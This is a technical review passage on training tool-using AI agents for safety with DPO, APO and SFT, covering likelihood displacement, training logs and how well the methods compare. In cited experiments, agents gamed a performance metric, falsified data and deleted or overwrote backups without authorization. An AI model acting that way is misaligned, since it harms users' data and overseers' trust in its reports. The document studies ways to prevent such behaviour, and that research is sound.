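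Kim and colleagues found that one gradient step on a single pair raised the probability of the preferred reply, but one step on a whole dataset lowered the probability of many preferred replies. They attribute the drops to correlations between replies in different pairs. Razin and colleagues saw drops with one prompt, but over a longer run, so the two results are compatible. Interactions between pairs matter for agents because a careful dataset also contains pairs in which the rejected action is a needless question. Training an agent not to ask about a cache could also make it less likely to ask about the backups.

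*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that displacement also occurs in agents that use tools. It studied agents trained with GRPO, not DPO, to answer questions by searching. By step 140, the first search in about 60% of failed attempts retrieved the same documents as the first search in a successful attempt. GRPO penalized those searches along with the wrong answers. Between steps 120 and 140, a single update lowered the probability of the correct attempts for more than half of the questions examined, and training later collapsed.

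### Two tool calls that differ in one argument

A minimal difference between the two actions in a branch pair isolates the decision, but it also seems to risk displacement, which the theory predicts when outputs are similar.

The problem comes from similarity between the two outputs, not from their shared history, since both outputs in any DPO pair follow the same input. In the fan-cleaning pair from *SafeBranch*, the outputs open with different reasoning and name different actions. Pairs with nearly identical outputs are harder. Suppose the user has allowed the agent to delete only last year's backups. The preferred action is `delete("backups/2025")` and the rejected one is `delete("backups/2026")`.

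The two calls are identical up to the year, so everything before it cancels. At the first token that differs, both calls have the same hidden vector, so the single-token theory applies. The output vectors for two recent years are probably similar, which meets the theory's first condition. Training then moves the model toward whatever separates "2025" from "2026", and "2024" might gain more than "2025". Deleting the 2024 backups would be a third action, also unauthorized.

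The closing quotation mark and bracket after the year probably add little to displacement, even though their hidden vectors are nearly the same in both calls. In the full theory, each product of hidden vectors has a coefficient that depends on how badly the model predicted the tokens concerned. The model is almost certain of these tokens in both calls, so their coefficients should be close to zero. CHES replaces all the coefficients with 1 and may therefore misjudge pairs like this one. It gives two identical outputs a score of zero, and nearly identical outputs should score close to that. Most pairs of clearly different outputs should score below zero once adjusted for length. A CHES filter, which removes the highest-scoring pairs, would therefore probably discard the nearly identical ones first. Razin and colleagues used chat data, so a trainer would need to test this on tool calls.

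A trainer can't judge the risk by comparing the wording of the two texts, because similar wording is not the same as similar vectors. Two refusals can share few words and still have similar vectors inside the model, while changing one word in a command can reverse its effect.

There is also good evidence for using pairs that differ only slightly. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo lightly revise replies from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and compared these pairs with ones in which it wrote the preferred reply from scratch. With the APO-zero loss, the light revisions raised the model's best score on MixEval-Hard, a test of difficult questions, by 7.65 points, while the replies written from scratch lowered it by 1.70. With ordinary DPO, the light revisions raised the best score by only 0.55. The gap between the losses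 was much smaller on a later version of the test (5.95 against 5.05). Small differences may therefore be most useful with a loss that directly raises the probability of the preferred output.

### Changing the loss

Several remedies add terms to the DPO loss or reweight it. Let $r_w$ and $r_l$ be $\beta$ times the change in log-probability of the preferred and rejected outputs, respectively, relative to the reference model.

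| Method | Loss on one pair |
|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$ |
| DPO with a likelihood term | $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l) - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ |
| DPO-Shift | $-\log \sigma(r_w - f\,r_l)$, with $0 < f < 1$ |
| APO-zero | $-\sigma(r_w) + \sigma(r_l)$ |
| APO-down | $\sigma(r_w) - \sigma(r_w - r_l)$ |

An SFT warm-up makes the preferred action more probable before DPO begins, but it doesn't change the DPO loss, so that probability can still fall during DPO. Razin and colleagues found this displacement both with and without a warm-up.

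The added likelihood term, with strength $\alpha$, is an SFT loss on the preferred output. It pushes up that output's probability, and the push doesn't weaken as the margin grows. IPR and Agentic-DPO both include such a term and did much worse without it. In the refusal experiment, adding the term prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering raised refusal rates more.

DPOP, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a penalty only when the preferred output is less probable than under the reference model. Deng and colleagues' remedy for GRPO also penalizes only decreases in probability. It applies to attempts that did at least as well as average, and only to the tokens responsible for the decrease. With this remedy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 48.3% accuracy on seven sets of search questions, compared with 39.6% for ordinary GRPO at its best checkpoint before training collapsed.

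DPO-Shift multiplies the rejected output's term by a factor $f$ below 1. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) proved that, to first order, this makes the preferred output more probable than standard DPO does when the gradients for the preferred and rejected outputs have a positive inner product. This condition held for 71.4% of UltraFeedback test pairs. The change usually also shrinks the margin between the two outputs, so they recommend keeping $f$ close to 1. In the *ACPO* experiments, DPO-Shift only partly stopped the decline in the preferred replies' reward.

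Anchored preference optimization (APO) gives each output its own term in the loss. APO-zero raises the preferred output's probability and lowers the rejected one's, and each term's effect weakens as its output moves away from its reference probability. The first step of APO-zero moves the model in the same direction as DPO, but later steps can differ. If $\beta = 0.1$, the rejected action's log-probability has fallen by 30, and the preferred action's hasn't changed, APO-zero gives raising the preferred action about 5.5 times the weight of lowering the rejected one, while DPO always weights the two equally. APO-down lowers the probability of both outputs, but lowers the rejected one's more. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues recommend it when the model's own replies are already better than the preferred ones, which shouldn't be the case when the preferred output corrects an unsafe action.

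None of these losses contains a term for overwriting the backups. If a remedy kept the probability of asking at 0.3, the two unsafe actions would still have a combined probability of 0.7. To reduce that probability, the trainer could collect new pairs from the updated agent, as Agentic-DPO does. Once overwriting became the agent's most likely mistake, it would be the rejected action in the new pairs.

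### APO-zero on branch pairs

With APO-zero, the results in *SafeBranch* depended on the starting model. The table compares the safe success rates with those for DPO.

| Loss and starting model | Test tasks | Added object | New target |
|---|---|---|---|
| APO-zero, no warm-up | 0.219 | 0.306 | 0.391 |
| APO-zero, after SFT warm-up | 0.125 | 0.211 | 0.239 |
| DPO, no warm-up | 0.250 | – | – |
| DPO, after SFT warm-up | 0.281 | 0.355 | 0.469 |

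The warm-up hurt APO-zero on all three sets of tasks. The drop on the 32 test tasks is small, from seven safe completions to four, but results also fell on the two larger sets. Each row comes from a single training run. *SafeBranch* attributes the result to sensitivity to the starting model. This may be because APO-zero is meant for preferred outputs that are better than the model's own, and the warm-up narrows that gap.

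DPO with a warm-up had the highest safe success rate on every set, so these results don't suggest that displacement hurt DPO's performance. They don't rule it out either, because *SafeBranch* reports the agents' behavior but not how the probabilities of the preferred and rejected actions changed.

### What to log during training

A trainer can detect displacement by logging how much the log-probabilities of the safe and unsafe actions have each changed from the reference model, along with the margin between them. The share of pairs whose safe action has lost probability is more informative than the average change, because a few large gains can raise the average and hide the losses. The trainer should also check held-out pairs, since Yang and colleagues found displacement on test data too.

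These logs can give an early warning. In Deng and colleagues' main example, the probability of correct attempts declined between about steps 60 and 120 while the reward was still rising. That probability then dropped sharply, and training broke down.

However, the logged probability is for one exact sentence, so it can fall harmlessly if the agent starts to word its question differently. At each checkpoint, the trainer should therefore also sample perhaps 100 actions from each of a set of held-out histories and sort them into safe actions, the rejected action and other unsafe actions. At the end of the three-action example, the problem would be obvious because about 83 of 100 samples would be overwrites.

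Sampling can miss rare actions. If the probability of wiping the disk rose from one in a million to one in a thousand, 100 samples would probably contain no wipes. For severe harms, the trainer can write a fixed list of unsafe commands and compute their log-probabilities directly, without running them. In this example, the log-probability of the wipe command would rise by 6.9. The list can't include every wording of a command, so the trainer still needs the samples.

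The trainer can then choose a checkpoint by the total probability of unsafe actions. In the three-action example, that total is lowest early in training, when the margin is 0.90. Choosing by the loss or the margin would instead select the last checkpoint.

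## Does the contrast add to training on corrected trajectories alone?

Finding realistic errors, checking that they are really unsafe and watching for displacement all take work. A trainer could skip that work by discarding the rejected half of each pair and running SFT on the corrected actions. The argument for keeping the rejected half has four parts:

1. SFT never shows the model the rejected action.
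2. Training that only raises the safe action's probability can leave the unsafe action likely.
3. A direct comparison lowers the unsafe action's probability.
4. As a result, the agent behaves more safely on tasks it hasn't seen.

*SafeBranch* argues that SFT teaches the agent what to do at a critical step but not what to avoid.

### What SFT does to an action it never sees

It's true that a plain SFT dataset contains no rejected actions, but the model doesn't need to see an action to make it less likely. The probabilities at one step sum to one, so raising one lowers others. In the disk-space example, two DPO updates raised the probability of asking from 0.100 to 0.335. A single SFT step can be made just large enough to reach the same level:

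| | Before | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about the backups | 0.100 | 0.335 | 0.335 |
| Delete the backups | 0.600 | 0.365 | 0.286 |
| Clear a cache | 0.200 | 0.192 | 0.253 |
| Anything else | 0.100 | 0.108 | 0.126 |

SFT achieves three quarters of DPO's reduction in deletions, even though its training data contains no deletions. The gap between the two methods also has to narrow as training continues, because once the agent asks 95% of the time, it can delete the backups at most 5% of the time under either method.

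This guarantee is weaker for real text because an agent can word its question in thousands of ways. Training might raise the probability of the exact sentence in the data from one in a million to one in a thousand, which leaves 99.9% for other outputs. Whether the deletion becomes more or less likely then depends on the parameters it shares with the question. If the safe and unsafe calls use the same format, SFT on the safe call could make both more likely and badly formatted calls less likely.

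*ORPO* (2024) provides some evidence that explicitly penalizing rejected replies has an effect beyond that of SFT on preferred replies alone. It adds a term to the SFT loss that compares the odds of the two kinds of reply. During training, the preferred replies became about as probable as under SFT, while the rejected ones became steadily less probable.

Shared parameters can also favor SFT. In the earlier example where the agent could ask, delete or overwrite the backups, DPO ended with a combined probability of 0.845 on the two unsafe actions. If the output vectors stay fixed, SFT on the agent's question would stop with a probability of 0.380 on asking and 0.310 on each unsafe action, or 0.620 combined. This is the safest point the model can reach. DPO moves past it because its loss keeps falling as the margin between the chosen and rejected actions grows.

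Showing the model a bad example can teach it the content it is meant to avoid. *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text* (Roger, 2023) trained a small model on passwords that appeared only in examples where the training discouraged it from writing them. The model then guessed those passwords 13% more often than chance. This risk matters most for rejected actions that contain something the agent didn't know, such as a leaked key or an unfamiliar way around a check, and less for the agent's own mistakes.

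### What the rejected half does during training

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, measured the two halves of the DPO update separately. They collected the finished model's replies to held-out prompts, then went back to earlier checkpoints and computed

$$\delta = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{end}} \cdot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{half}},$$

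where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}$ is the SFT loss on those final replies and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{half}}$ is the part of the DPO loss that raises preferred replies or the part that lowers rejected ones. If $\delta$ is positive, a small step on that half moves the model toward its eventual behavior.

On prompts like those in the training data, the preferred half produced nearly all the improvement, and the rejected half had no clear effect. On prompts from a different chat dataset, the preferred half drove the improvement at first, while the rejected half worked against it. Later in training, they switched roles. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest that rejected replies may help explain why DPO generalizes better than SFT.

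The score measures movement toward the model's final state, which isn't necessarily an improvement. The DPO experiments also used chat data and models with fewer than 3 billion parameters. Still, the result is a reason to test whether the contrast helps on unfamiliar tasks.

*How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) reports a much larger effect. During one critical phase of training, each additional wrong answer could improve accuracy ten times as much as an additional right one. Plausible wrong answers worked best, which fits the case for near misses. But choosing a correct answer differs from avoiding a harmful action partway through a task.

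### Seven, eight and nine tasks

The most direct safety comparison is in *SafeBranch*, which trained the same household agent with SFT alone, with DPO alone, and with an SFT warm-up followed by DPO.

| Version of the agent | Tasks completed safely (of 32) | Safety conditions met | Safe success, added object | Safe success, new target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1 | 27.3% | 0.051 | 0.048 |
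| SFT alone | 7 | 42.2% | 0.347 | 0.434 |
| DPO alone | 8 | 48.8% | – | – |
| SFT, then DPO | 9 | 46.7% | 0.355 | 0.469 |

On the 32 test tasks, SFT alone produced six of the eight additional safe completions. With DPO added, the safe completion rate was 0.281 rather than 0.219, a difference of two tasks. Assuming the tasks are independent, the 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from about 15 percentage points in favor of SFT alone to 27 in favor of adding DPO.

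Both agents attempted the same tasks, so comparing them task by task could be more precise, but *SafeBranch* gives only totals. The evidence would be weak even in the best case for DPO, where its agent succeeded on all seven tasks that the SFT agent completed and on two more. If neither method were better, there would be a 50% chance that the same agent succeeded on both tasks where their results differed.

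The sets with altered tasks are larger, but the leads there are only 0.8 and 3.5 percentage points, each give or take about 11 points. *SafeBranch* lists 147 tasks with an added object and 138 with a new target, but the rates for the agent trained with SFT and DPO match whole numbers of tasks only if those counts are reversed (49 of 138 and 69 of 147). The SFT agent's rate with an added object, however, matches the stated count (51 of 147).

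Unfinished runs might explain the mismatch, but the first agent's two results might instead be in the wrong columns. If so, it beat SFT by 12 points with added objects and trailed it by 8 with new targets. Its average lead over the two sets is about 2 points either way, well within the uncertainty.

The share of safety conditions met rose more clearly, from 39.0% with SFT to 58.9% on tasks with an added object, and from 68.9% to 79.5% on tasks with a new target. The average gain of 15 points would be the same if the two column labels were swapped. An agent can meet more conditions without completing more tasks safely, because leaving one cabinet open is enough to make a task count as unsafe.

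This may be the best sign in *SafeBranch* that the contrast helps, and it appears on unfamiliar tasks, as the work on chat models would suggest. However, the same agent scores only 53.5% on these two sets in the separate count by hazard type. There is no such count for the SFT agent, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

The ranking also depends on when training stops. After 30 steps, safe success was 0.281 for SFT followed by DPO, 0.219 for SFT alone and 0.031 for DPO alone. After 90 steps, it was 0.250 for DPO alone, 0.156 for SFT alone and 0.100 for the combination. The researchers list five checkpoints for SFT and seven for the combination, and they chose the best one on the test tasks, so the combination had more chances to score well by luck. It also had more training, because its 30 steps of DPO came after the SFT warm-up.

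The training data may also have differed. The main text says that SFT used only the 475 branch pairs, while an appendix says the SFT data also included the steps around each corrected action. If the appendix is right, the comparison didn't isolate the effect of the rejected actions.

In one *SafeBranch* example, the SFT agent wipes a dirty plate correctly, then repeatedly places a peach on it without finishing the task. *SafeBranch* interprets this as a sign that imitation teaches safe actions but not when they apply. But at the selected checkpoints, SFT alone and SFT followed by DPO each completed 19 of 32 test tasks, so such loops can't have given SFT a general disadvantage.

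### Other safety results

Uyar also compared SFT and DPO on the same corrected actions, and both made the agent worse. Each version of the agent attempted eight held-out scenarios in two variants, three times each, for 48 runs.

| Version of the agent | Runs with a severe violation | Runs that met the target safely | Scenarios with a severe violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| DPO | 6 | 0 | 2 |
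| SFT | 9 | 0 | 3 |

DPO did less damage than SFT, as expected if the contrast helps. But the 48 runs are far from independent. The untrained agent's three violations all came from one variant of one scenario, so they are closer to one repeated failure than to three separate ones. The agents had violations in only one, two and three of the eight scenarios, so the ranking could easily change with a different set of scenarios.

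The type of violation also changed. All three of the untrained agent's severe violations were data falsification, as were six of the SFT agent's nine. The DPO agent had none of this type, but it gamed its performance metric in three runs and broke the rules in other ways in three more. Training may have suppressed one unsafe action while others took its place, but the numbers are too small to tell.

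Neither trained agent met its target safely in any run, and neither ever refused a task. They seem to have become less competent rather than more cautious. Both learned from the same 72 corrections written from templates, so the quality of the corrections may have mattered more than the choice of loss.

Yu's experiment with banking, travel and office tasks is better evidence that the rejected half of a pair can improve safety. The agent had already had SFT on its own compliant successes. DPO then cut the share of runs that broke the policy by nearly two thirds when every rejected attempt contained a violation. It didn't help when the rejected attempts were failures without violations, so more training on good attempts can't explain the improvement. Part of the improvement, though, came from the agent avoiding restricted tools.

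In Kovalenko and Redchych's simulated office, DPO added nothing to further SFT. In FATE, SFT on the selected repairs accounted for most of the improvement. Contrast seems most likely to help when the agent still makes the rejected mistake after SFT, as Yu's agent did in more than a quarter of its runs.

### Evidence from capability

Studies of capability have more data, and most found that contrast helps. Song and colleagues compared ETO with SFT on two base models besides Llama-2-7B. With ETO, Llama-2-13B scored 4.4 points higher than with SFT on WebShop, 3.3 higher on familiar ScienceWorld tasks and 11.0 higher on unfamiliar ones. Mistral-7B gained 6.1, 4.7 and 10.3 points on the same tests. Both models again gained most on the unfamiliar tasks.

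ETO's agents learned from extra attempts as well as from contrast. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which uses extra attempts without the contrast, did worse than ETO in these experiments. But Lan and colleagues used harder versions of the tasks, and on those, both rejection-sampling fine-tuning and SFT did better than ETO on all three datasets.

Chen and Yuille provide a cleaner comparison because they also ran SFT on the same expert actions in the same variety of formats. The table shows averages over their benchmarks, with three training runs per method:

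| Average score | 2B model | 4B model | 9B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 40.7 | 46.2 | 55.0 |
| SFT with several formats | 57.2 | 57.9 | 64.6 |
| DFT | 59.9 | 61.4 | 67.9 |
| Agentic-DPO | 66.0 | 68.4 | 73.0 |

More than half of the improvement over plain SFT came from the extra formats. Adding the contrast raised the average by a further 8 to 11 points. DFT, a version of SFT with a modified loss and no rejected actions, achieved about a third of that further gain. Comparing DPO only with plain SFT will therefore overestimate what the rejected actions contribute.

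Contrast also reduced the amount of data needed on StableToolBench, where the 2-billion-parameter model did as well with Agentic-DPO on a quarter of the expert trajectories as with SFT on all of them. Chen and Yuille also trained a 9-billion-parameter model on one collection of tool calls and tested it on the live split of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard. The model scored 56.1 before training, 51.5 after SFT and 57.2 after Agentic-DPO.

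These results make it plausible that contrast helps with safety, but they don't establish it. A capability benchmark scores the agent on finding the expert's action, and ordinary mistakes are common enough to provide many rejected examples. A safety test also has to measure whether the agent still acts when it should.

### Using failures without DPO

SFT can also use failed trajectories. One approach is to keep them in the training data and label them as failures in the prompt, so that the model learns what both successes and failures look like. The trainer leaves out the failure label at test time. Lan and colleagues tested a version called negative-aware training (NAT) and compared it with SFT on all the expert's trajectories and with SFT on only the successful ones.

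| Success rate | WebShop, large | WebShop, small | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on everything | 37.2% | 39.6% | 53.0% |
| Failures labeled in the prompt (NAT) | 37.2% | 40.4% | 54.0% |
| SFT on successes only | 46.4% | 39.6% | 61.0% |
| SFT with useful parts of failures | 58.4% | 46.8% | 68.5% |

Labels barely helped, and in two of the three datasets the agent did much better when the trainer discarded the failures. Nearly two thirds of the trajectories in the large WebShop dataset were failures, so the model spent most of its training on them and depended on the label to keep what it learned from them out of its normal behavior. A safety trainer would rely on the same separation to stop an agent from deleting backups.

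Lan and colleagues got far better results by keeping only the useful parts of failed expert attempts, which they found by restarting their agent partway through each one. If the agent could finish the task from a given point, they treated the expert's actions up to there as helpful and trained on them. If it succeeded from one point but failed from the next, they assumed the expert had made a mistake in between. They then looked for a successful continuation from the later point and trained only on the actions after that point, so the agent learned to recover from the mistake without learning to make it.

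Extra exploration explains some of the gain, but the method still scored about 5 or 6 points higher on each dataset than rejection-sampling fine-tuning with the same number of simulations.

The same idea could work for the disk-space agent. The trainer would keep the agent's 13 harmless steps, leave the deletion at step 14 in the history but mask it from the loss so the agent isn't trained to imitate it, and train on a continuation in which the agent stops and tells the user. The trainer would still need a safety check at each restart, because a continuation can complete the task and still be unsafe.

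### A fair comparison

To find out whether the contrast helps, a trainer would use one set of histories and corrected actions for every version of the agent:

| Training | What it tests |
|---|---|
| SFT on the corrected actions | How much the corrections achieve alone |
| The same SFT, with as much compute as DPO | Whether more training explains a gain |
| DPO without a warm-up | Whether the pairs work without imitation first |
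| SFT warm-up, then DPO | Whether contrast adds to imitation |
| SFT warm-up, then DPO with harmless rejected actions | Whether the rejected action has to be unsafe |

If a DPO step takes 1.6 times as much compute as an SFT step, as it did for Agentic-DPO, SFT would get 160 steps for every 100 of DPO. The trainer should also try the same number of learning rates and checkpoints for each method, choose among them using a separate set of development tasks, and leave the test tasks unused until the end.

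Each version needs several training runs with different random seeds, because one lucky run could easily hide the effect of contrast or be mistaken for it. In one of Chen and Yuille's robustness tests, the accuracy of the agent trained by SFT with several formats had a standard deviation of 21.9 points over three seeds.

The test set would also have to be much larger. If the agents' true safe success rates were 0.219 and 0.281, each agent would have to attempt about 750 tasks for an 80% chance of a statistically significant difference. If both agents attempted the same tasks and had different outcomes on a fifth of them, about 400 would be enough. The tasks should include some without hazards, to catch needless precautions, and some with kinds of hazard absent from the training pairs, where the contrast might matter most.

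Finally, the trainer should record both the agent's behavior and the probabilities it assigns to the safe and unsafe actions on held-out histories. If SFT lowers the probability of the unsafe actions as much as DPO does, the rejected examples are unnecessary for those tasks. If DPO lowers it further but the agent doesn't complete more tasks safely, the remaining failures probably come from steps or hazards that the pairs don't cover, and collecting more corrections would be a better use of effort than changing the loss.
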